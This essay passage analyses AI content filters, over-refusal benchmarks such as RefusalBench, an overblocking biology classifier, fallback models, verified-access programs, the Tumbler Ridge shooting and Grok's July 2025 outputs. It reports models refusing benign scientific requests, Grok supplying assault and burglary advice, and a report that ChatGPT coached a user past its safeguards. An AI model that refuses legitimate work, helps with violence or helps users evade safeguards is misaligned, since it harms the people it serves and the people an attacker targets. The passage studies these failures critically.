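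Filters for offensive language had a worse problem, because their mistakes affected some groups more than others. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. The error began with the people who labeled the tweets. Labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. The same word can be an insult from a stranger or a greeting between friends, and a classifier given only the word has no information about who is speaking to whom.

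It is less clear how far this bias survives in current chatbots. Weidener and colleagues cite SORRY-Bench, a 2025 test in which changes of phrasing, dialect and formatting substantially altered how often models refused. That test used requests that models ought to refuse, so it does not show that speakers of African American English had more harmless requests refused. A company could check this fairly easily by writing the same harmless requests in both dialects and comparing how often its model refuses them.

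### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked nearly all of biology. Flagged questions went to an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), according to HLTH (2026). Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology triggered the filter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the overblocking became a running joke, with one observer complaining that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made." Other users said that harmless requests had stopped their sessions in the middle of a task.

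Anthropic refused these requests only because it was worried about weapons, not because it found them offensive. It did not consider babies an improper subject, and a medical student's polite question fared no better than a rude one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" and expected many false alarms. The company's tests had found that the model could give a weapon-maker significant uplift. The paper also argues that helpful and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Sophisticated attackers know this and can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

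Anthropic used biology as a stand-in for uplift because its classifier could not yet reliably identify the dangerous requests, though it never claimed that every biology question was dangerous. It drew a safety margin around harmful and dual-use requests and blocked requests in that margin even though they were very likely harmless. At launch, the margin covered most of the subject. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

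This defense is stronger than it may sound, because a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the model she would have been using if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, while programmers and lawyers got the new one. The threshold rule also supports blocking on very slight suspicion when the fallback is only slightly worse for the user and a missed request could be catastrophic. But that rule applies only if a missed request can do some damage. An explanation of how babies are made doesn't help an attacker, so no suspicion about the person asking could justify blocking it. The only possible justification is that the classifier is imprecise, which is a reason to improve it quickly.

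pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted the model as a big advance for drug discovery, and that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that it would reroute questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Criticism of the promotion was fair, because the people with most reason to be excited by the announcement couldn't use what it described.

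In August Anthropic replaced the classifier. Staff rewrote its "constitution," the written rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, and spelled out the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked on Fable 5, and Opus 5 now answers them instead. Anthropic admits that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

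The 85 percent cut covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often, though Anthropic says it checked that harmful and dual-use research would still generally trigger it. Even so, a cut that large within about two months suggests that most of the original overrefusal was avoidable with more work, and that very little of it came from hard cases like vaccines and venom.

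### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues tested how well models separate safe biology from risky biology in May 2026, shortly before Fable 5 came out. They wrote 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The three prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work on different targets:

- a "benign" prompt uses a human protein with no biosecurity warning;
- a "borderline" prompt uses a protein from a germ that needs a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority;
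- a "dual-use" prompt uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism on the US government's list of dangerous agents or one that needs the highest level of laboratory security.

In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human receptor in the first prompt, a tuberculosis protein in the second and a staphylococcus toxin in the third. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals should come from the target. The researchers ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models, and three other AI models judged whether each answer was a refusal.

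Strict refusals ranged from 0.1 percent of answers for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi refused 91.5 percent of the benign prompts, nearly the same share as of the dual-use ones, so its high refusal rate is not good evidence that it is the safest of the 19 models.

To measure how well a model discriminates, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

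> J = share of risky prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that refuses nothing. A model that refuses every risky prompt and no benign one scores 1. The last column of this table replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 others that the researchers wrote to be plainly harmful:

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
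|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi and Llama ranked lowest for discrimination, although they were at opposite ends of the refusal ranking. Grok had the highest J, but six models refused more often.

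Gemini's scores on the two versions of J differ sharply, which exposes the benchmark's main weakness. The dual-use prompts all have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a staphylococcus toxin could lead to an antidote, yet the first version of J counts refusing to design the protein as a success. Gemini refused few of these prompts but 96 percent of the plainly harmful ones, so it may have been judging requests by their purpose, as a model arguably should. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which refusals of borderline and dual-use prompts were correct without expert review. The low scores for Kimi and Opus 4.7 are more reliable because they hold under both versions.

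J also weighs missed danger and overrefusal equally. A company worried about an epidemic could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6, which refused every dual-use prompt but also a third of the benign ones, to Grok, which let 18 percent of the dual-use prompts through.

That argument doesn't work for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's earlier Opus models already refused all the dual-use prompts. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate for benign prompts rose from 33.3 to 76.6 percent. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were benign. The change might have made the model harder to trick, which the benchmark didn't test, but it didn't make the model safer on these prompts.

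The Claude models' refusals depended on the task as well as the topic. When the target was a human protein, the four models together refused 10 percent of requests to predict a structure and 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. A designed enzyme is closer to something a person could make and use, so the filter roughly tracked uplift, but it was still too crude for a working scientist. A scientist who needs a predicted structure, then a sequence, then a binding protein would get through all three steps only about 31 percent of the time, given the Claude models' average refusal rates for benign targets and assuming each refusal is independent.

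Safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8 percent of the Claude refusals, and the researchers think a filter around the model produced many of them. The results therefore describe what a customer of each company gets, which may differ from what the model would do without the filter.

All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, which has an interest in models helping with biological research. That may have influenced what they chose to count, such as researchers' wasted time rather than the danger of an answer. It doesn't obviously bias the figures, since they published the 141 prompts and their code, and they counted dual-use refusals as successes, which favors the stricter models. All 19 models are now at least six months old, and the newest models may rank quite differently.

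### Answers that leave out the hazardous part

The mildest remedy for needless refusals is to answer most of the question. For example, a model can explain why a virus spreads between mammals without listing the mutations that would help it. This works for dangerous topics when the hazard lies in a few details, as it often does. Most students would never notice the omission, but it doesn't help professionals who need those details.

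Partial answers are also easy to do badly. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help on 64 percent of the dual-use prompts, leaving something out and adding warnings. Weidener and colleagues did not check what it had left out, and they point out that a partial answer might be a harmless redirection or a complete procedure with a disclaimer. A disclaimer doesn't lower uplift, so a company has to test whether the remaining text would still help an attacker.

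Answering a request but leaving out the offensive part mostly fails, because that part is often what the user wanted, as with a filthy limerick. This approach works better for arguments. A model asked for an essay against immigration can leave out a sneer at immigrants and keep every reason, as long as it doesn't also weaken them.

### Fallback

Sending a question to a weaker model makes sense when the concern is danger, because a weaker model provides less uplift. It doesn't help with offense, because an older model can write a slur as well as a newer one, and the person it describes will be just as hurt.

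Fallback depends on a capability gap between the two models, which changes when either model is replaced. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback within about two months. Each replacement makes the fallback less annoying for honest users but also helps dishonest users more, so the company has to test the weaker model for uplift too. If the weaker model eventually becomes dangerous enough to need the same filter, the company will have no safe model to send the question to.

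Companies should also tell users when a switch happens. A scientist who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote step six may trust it as much as step five.

### Verified access

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that a system detect questions that are harmless from one person and harmful from another, then find out who is asking before deciding whether to answer.

When Weidener and colleagues added an instruction saying that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62 percent of a sample of benign prompts, up from 42 percent without it. The researchers don't know why. People who try to get around filters often make such claims, so the filter may have treated this one as a warning sign. Ignoring an unverified credential is sensible, but penalizing the claim hurts the many people who are telling the truth.

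Anthropic reported protein-design results obtained partly with its Mythos model. At the time, its *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that life-science research tasks were "currently blocked in our most capable model," so outside scientists couldn't do the same work with the best model on general sale. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards.

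For security professionals, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October. This is better than all-or-nothing access, because someone who tests a company's defenses needs more access than someone who patches its software. An earlier version of the rules, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, separated dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, from activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. Applicants could unlock only the dual-use work through the program, which is sound because a real credential does not create a legitimate need for ransomware.

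Verification can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. A large university can probably meet these conditions, but a graduate student in a poor country or a retired virologist with a good idea may not be able to, even though neither is a threat.

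Verifying users can also let the wrong people in. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant any harm. A biology degree makes an innocent explanation more likely, but someone with that training could also carry out an attack more easily. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programs, and the scientists in those programs would have excellent credentials. A company therefore has to keep monitoring verified users and limit them to the work they applied for.

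Of these measures, only age checks are worth using for offensive content. Users should not have to prove they are comedians to get a rude joke, and a database of people who asked for one would itself be a risk. For contested opinions, a company can ask its model to write the same post for each side of an argument and investigate whenever the model writes only one.

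## Where dangerous requests are missed

A model that confuses offense with danger might also answer a dangerous request because it is worded neutrally. Staff, journalists and politicians might likewise focus on whatever offends them, even when something else is more likely to get someone hurt. Both ideas are plausible but hard to test, because people complain about needless refusals, but someone who gets help with a weapon is unlikely to report it.

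For biology, the first idea already looks doubtful, since Claude Opus 4.6 refused every one of RefusalBench's politely worded dual-use prompts.

### Hate and weapons compared

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories, counting four of the models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer did what the user had asked. The models declined 77 percent of the requests and complied at least partly with 21 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the provider's filter blocked the request before the model could answer.

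The table gives the share of prompts that seven of the models declined:

| Model | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons | Violent crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 57% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 100% | 100% |

If offensiveness drove refusals, models should decline hate more often than weapons. Eight of the 16 models did, including all of Anthropic's, but seven declined weapons more often, including all of OpenAI's, and one declined both equally often. All 16 declined violent crimes more often than hate, but this does not clearly show that danger drives refusals, because requests for violence are often offensive as well as dangerous. For example, one prompt asked for a tutorial on paralyzing someone with a knife,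 which a filter for either property would catch.

The weapons figures are also very rough, because there were only 10 weapons prompts, compared with 24 for hate, and the percentages leave out anything the provider's filter blocked. For Opus 4.6, the published totals imply that Anthropic's filter blocked four of the ten weapons prompts and the model declined three of the other six, so a customer would have been blocked or refused on seven of the ten. If the model had declined two more, its rate for weapons would have matched its rate for hate. Qwen3-8B declined 70 percent of weapons prompts without reasoning and 38 percent with it, although its overall rate was 68 percent both times.

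GPT-5.5, the judge, refused to classify 17 of the answers. The published rates imply that at least 12 of these answered weapons prompts, even though the study had more than twice as many hate prompts as weapons prompts. So the judge, or a filter around it, seems to have reacted more strongly to weapons than to hate, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

A more basic problem is that the researchers used only prompts that Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier, had already labeled unsafe, which excluded 87 of the 440 in their main source. Some of the 87 were presumably harmless, but any dangerous prompts that Llama Guard missed because of their neutral wording would also have been excluded, so the study could not detect the kind of miss that matters most here.

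### Disapproval as a reason to refuse

The models gave an ethical reason in 70 percent of their refusals and no reason in 23 percent. They cited the company's rules in only 6 percent. Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 percent of its refusals. Li and colleagues define an ethical reason broadly enough to include the risk of harm, so both "this could kill people" and "this is degrading" count. But most of the models also told users in more than half of their refusals that the request itself was wrong.

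Disapproval is a good reason to decline to write a racist leaflet, because the objection is to what the text expresses, but it is a poor reason to refuse dangerous help. A virologist who asks how a pathogen spreads has usually done nothing wrong, and the reason to withhold some details is that a stranger could misuse the same answer. Disapproval also depends on what the user reveals. An attacker can avoid it by leaving out his motive, and the answer is just as useful to him.

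A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its refusal, so these figures don't prove that models judge requests by their immorality instead of their danger. They do show what users are told. A user who is told that his question is immoral may ask again with a more respectable reason. About 40 percent of refusals on suicide and self-harm included moral criticism. Li and colleagues worry that this could shame or provoke people who are already distressed, though they did not test how users respond.

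### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months before the school shooting in Canada. Its automated system flagged her account in June 2025 for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities," according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that human reviewers considered telling the police but decided against it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning." Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI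 says it discovered only after her name became public.

Victims, their families, the school district and the province have filed 41 lawsuits in California against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They claim that two employees who reviewed the shooter's account thought she was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some plaintiffs also allege that the company's public relations staff overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the executive they blame took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has ruled on these claims. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologized to the town for not alerting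 the police.

The software found the account, and a person read the conversations and took them seriously enough to ban her. The mistake came at the last step, where OpenAI already had a separate rule based only on danger, so this is not the kind of missed danger the hypothesis predicts.

The case shows the limits of using the same penalty for very different conduct. A ban works fairly well against someone who uses ChatGPT to write abusive messages, because it takes away the tool. It does much less to stop someone who is thinking of shooting people, since she still has her plan and may still have a gun. It can also leave the company knowing less about her.

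Refusal counts have a similar limit. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That is evidence that the model often behaved as intended. The refusals may also reveal a lot about her, depending on what she asked for. A user who keeps requesting gory stories is much less alarming than one who keeps requesting a plan for violence. If a company records both kinds of request only as "violence", it can't tell these users apart by counting refusals.

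The chats should soon make this clearer. In early December a judge ordered their release with only narrow redactions, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites an earlier magazine report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

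### When to call the police

OpenAI's 2025 standard of "credible and imminent planning" resembles the *Brandenburg* test for incitement, which is a poor model for deciding when to alert the police. Courts protect speech about distant violence partly because the police still have time to prevent it, but the police can use that time only if somebody tells them about the threat. A company that waits until an attack is imminent leaves them little time to stop it, whereas in this case an earlier report would have given them eight months.

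The law on threats doesn't require imminence, but it is also hard to apply to private chats, so an alarming chat may not be a crime. A threat causes no fear or disruption if the intended victim never learns of it, and recklessness is difficult to prove if the user thought nobody else would read her words.

A company that refers a user to the police is asking them to find out more, so it can reasonably act on much less evidence than a conviction requires. The same rule applies to referrals as to blocking requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mistaken referral does $20,000 of harm to an innocent user. An attack would do $100 million of damage, and the police would have a 10 percent chance of preventing it if the company told them. Failing to refer a real attacker then leads to an average of $10 million in preventable damage. The company should call the police whenever the chance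 that a user is a real attacker exceeds 20,000/10,020,000, or about 1 in 500.

At a threshold of 1 in 500, nearly everyone the company reported would be harmless. Some would be novelists, and others would be unhappy people who had said something awful. If users expected a police visit, those with violent thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them toward help. When OpenAI described its referrals in 2025, Futurism warned that "swatters" could pose as someone else and make threats to send the police to that person's door. These problems justify careful human review and a higher threshold, but they don't justify waiting until violence is imminent.

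OpenAI has since loosened its rule. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account. She sent her letter 16 days after the shooting and dated some of the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so part of it probably came before the shooting. She didn't mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old rule, which might have been the most useful step. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

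The rule OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires an "imminent and credible risk." A reviewer would probably struggle to judge that an attack is imminent when the user hasn't mentioned a time. In similar cases, European courts consider the speaker and the circumstances without requiring that violence be imminent. OpenAI could likewise drop "imminent" and consider how likely and how serious the violence would be.

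In court, OpenAI denies that it had any legal duty to warn. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to a psychotherapist, because California requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It says the therapist's duty covers a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person." OpenAI's own rule is broader in one respect, because it no longer requires a named target. A company can sensibly promise more than the law requires, but plaintiffs may then cite that promise against it.

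OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This argument might defeat a claim based on what ChatGPT wrote. It is weaker against the claim about the police, which concerns what employees did after reading what a user wrote.

### Grok in July 2025

The second idea, that people pay attention to what is offensive, has better support. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Around the same time, users asked it how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political commentator, and assault him. Grok reportedly answered with a list of tools and an estimate of when he would be asleep, based on the times he usually posted.

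xAI's first public statement said the company had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X." It did not mention the advice about Stancil. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the antisemitic posts. Turkey blocked insults to its president and to religion, and a Polish minister promised to report Grok to the European Commission after it abused Polish politicians. Journalists did cover the threat to Stancil, and he talked about suing, but the official responses were overwhelmingly about hatred and insult.

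Some of that emphasis is justified. Millions of people could see the praise for Hitler, and its harm went beyond offense, because Jewish users saw contempt for them coming from a major platform's own software. Nobody is known to have acted on the advice about Stancil, but it was probably the most dangerous thing Grok wrote that week. Because a list of tools contains no hate speech, a filter that did exactly what xAI promised would have let it through.

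xAI published a longer explanation on July 12. It blamed a faulty update that had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The company said the result was "unethical or controversial opinions," which is an odd description of burglary advice, though it also mentioned a failure to refuse "unsavory requests."

The explanation suggests how merged categories could cause a model to miss a dangerous request. If a model has learned to refuse slurs and burglary tips for similar reasons, an instruction to worry less about offending people could weaken both refusals. That would fit the finding that Gemma's internal directions for refusing hate and crime were very similar. But the instruction to match users' tone could also explain the episode, since the people asking about Stancil wanted violent answers. xAI said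 it had run experiments to find which instructions were responsible. It blamed both but linked the failure to refuse to the tone instruction, which makes merged categories a less likely cause.

### Does merging the categories cause the misses?

The answers to several harmless-looking questions can add up to dangerous help. OpenAI acknowledges that a message may seem harmless on its own while the pattern across a user's conversations is worrying. The Florida State University suits allege such a pattern. A filter that scores each message separately will miss these patterns, even if it ignores offensive language.

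Merging offensiveness with dangerousness makes this problem worse. A slur is normally offensive in the message where it appears, so a company can check for slurs one message at a time. But whether help is dangerous may depend on what the user asked last week, so a company that checks for weapons requests the same way will miss some dangerous ones. The remedy is to look at more of the conversation. Reading people's old chats is a serious intrusion on their privacy, which a company can justify when it might prevent a massacre but hardly when it is looking for crude jokes.

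Merging can also waste reviewers' time. Suppose a team receives 1,000 flags a day, 950 for abuse and 50 for planned violence, but can read only 500. If it reads them in the order they arrive, about 25 of the violence flags will wait until at least the next day. If it reads the violence flags first, none will wait, even without a better classifier or more staff. OpenAI says it escalates signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, which should avoid much of this problem if the first reviewers reach those cases quickly.

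Merging the two categories probably causes some misses, through shared thresholds, shared review queues and filters that read one message at a time. But the evidence for this is mostly arithmetic and reasoning about how the systems work. Nobody has published an experiment in which a company separates the categories, keeps everything else the same and counts how many dangerous requests still get through. Half of Li and colleagues' models declined hate requests more often than weapons requests, but that result can't substitute for the experiment, since the models' answers may reflect the particular prompts or a filter that the percentages left out.

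Merging offensiveness with dangerousness seems to have played little part in the deadliest case. OpenAI's reviewers distinguished Van Rootselaar's account from ordinary abuse well enough to ask whether she was dangerous, but then applied too demanding a standard.
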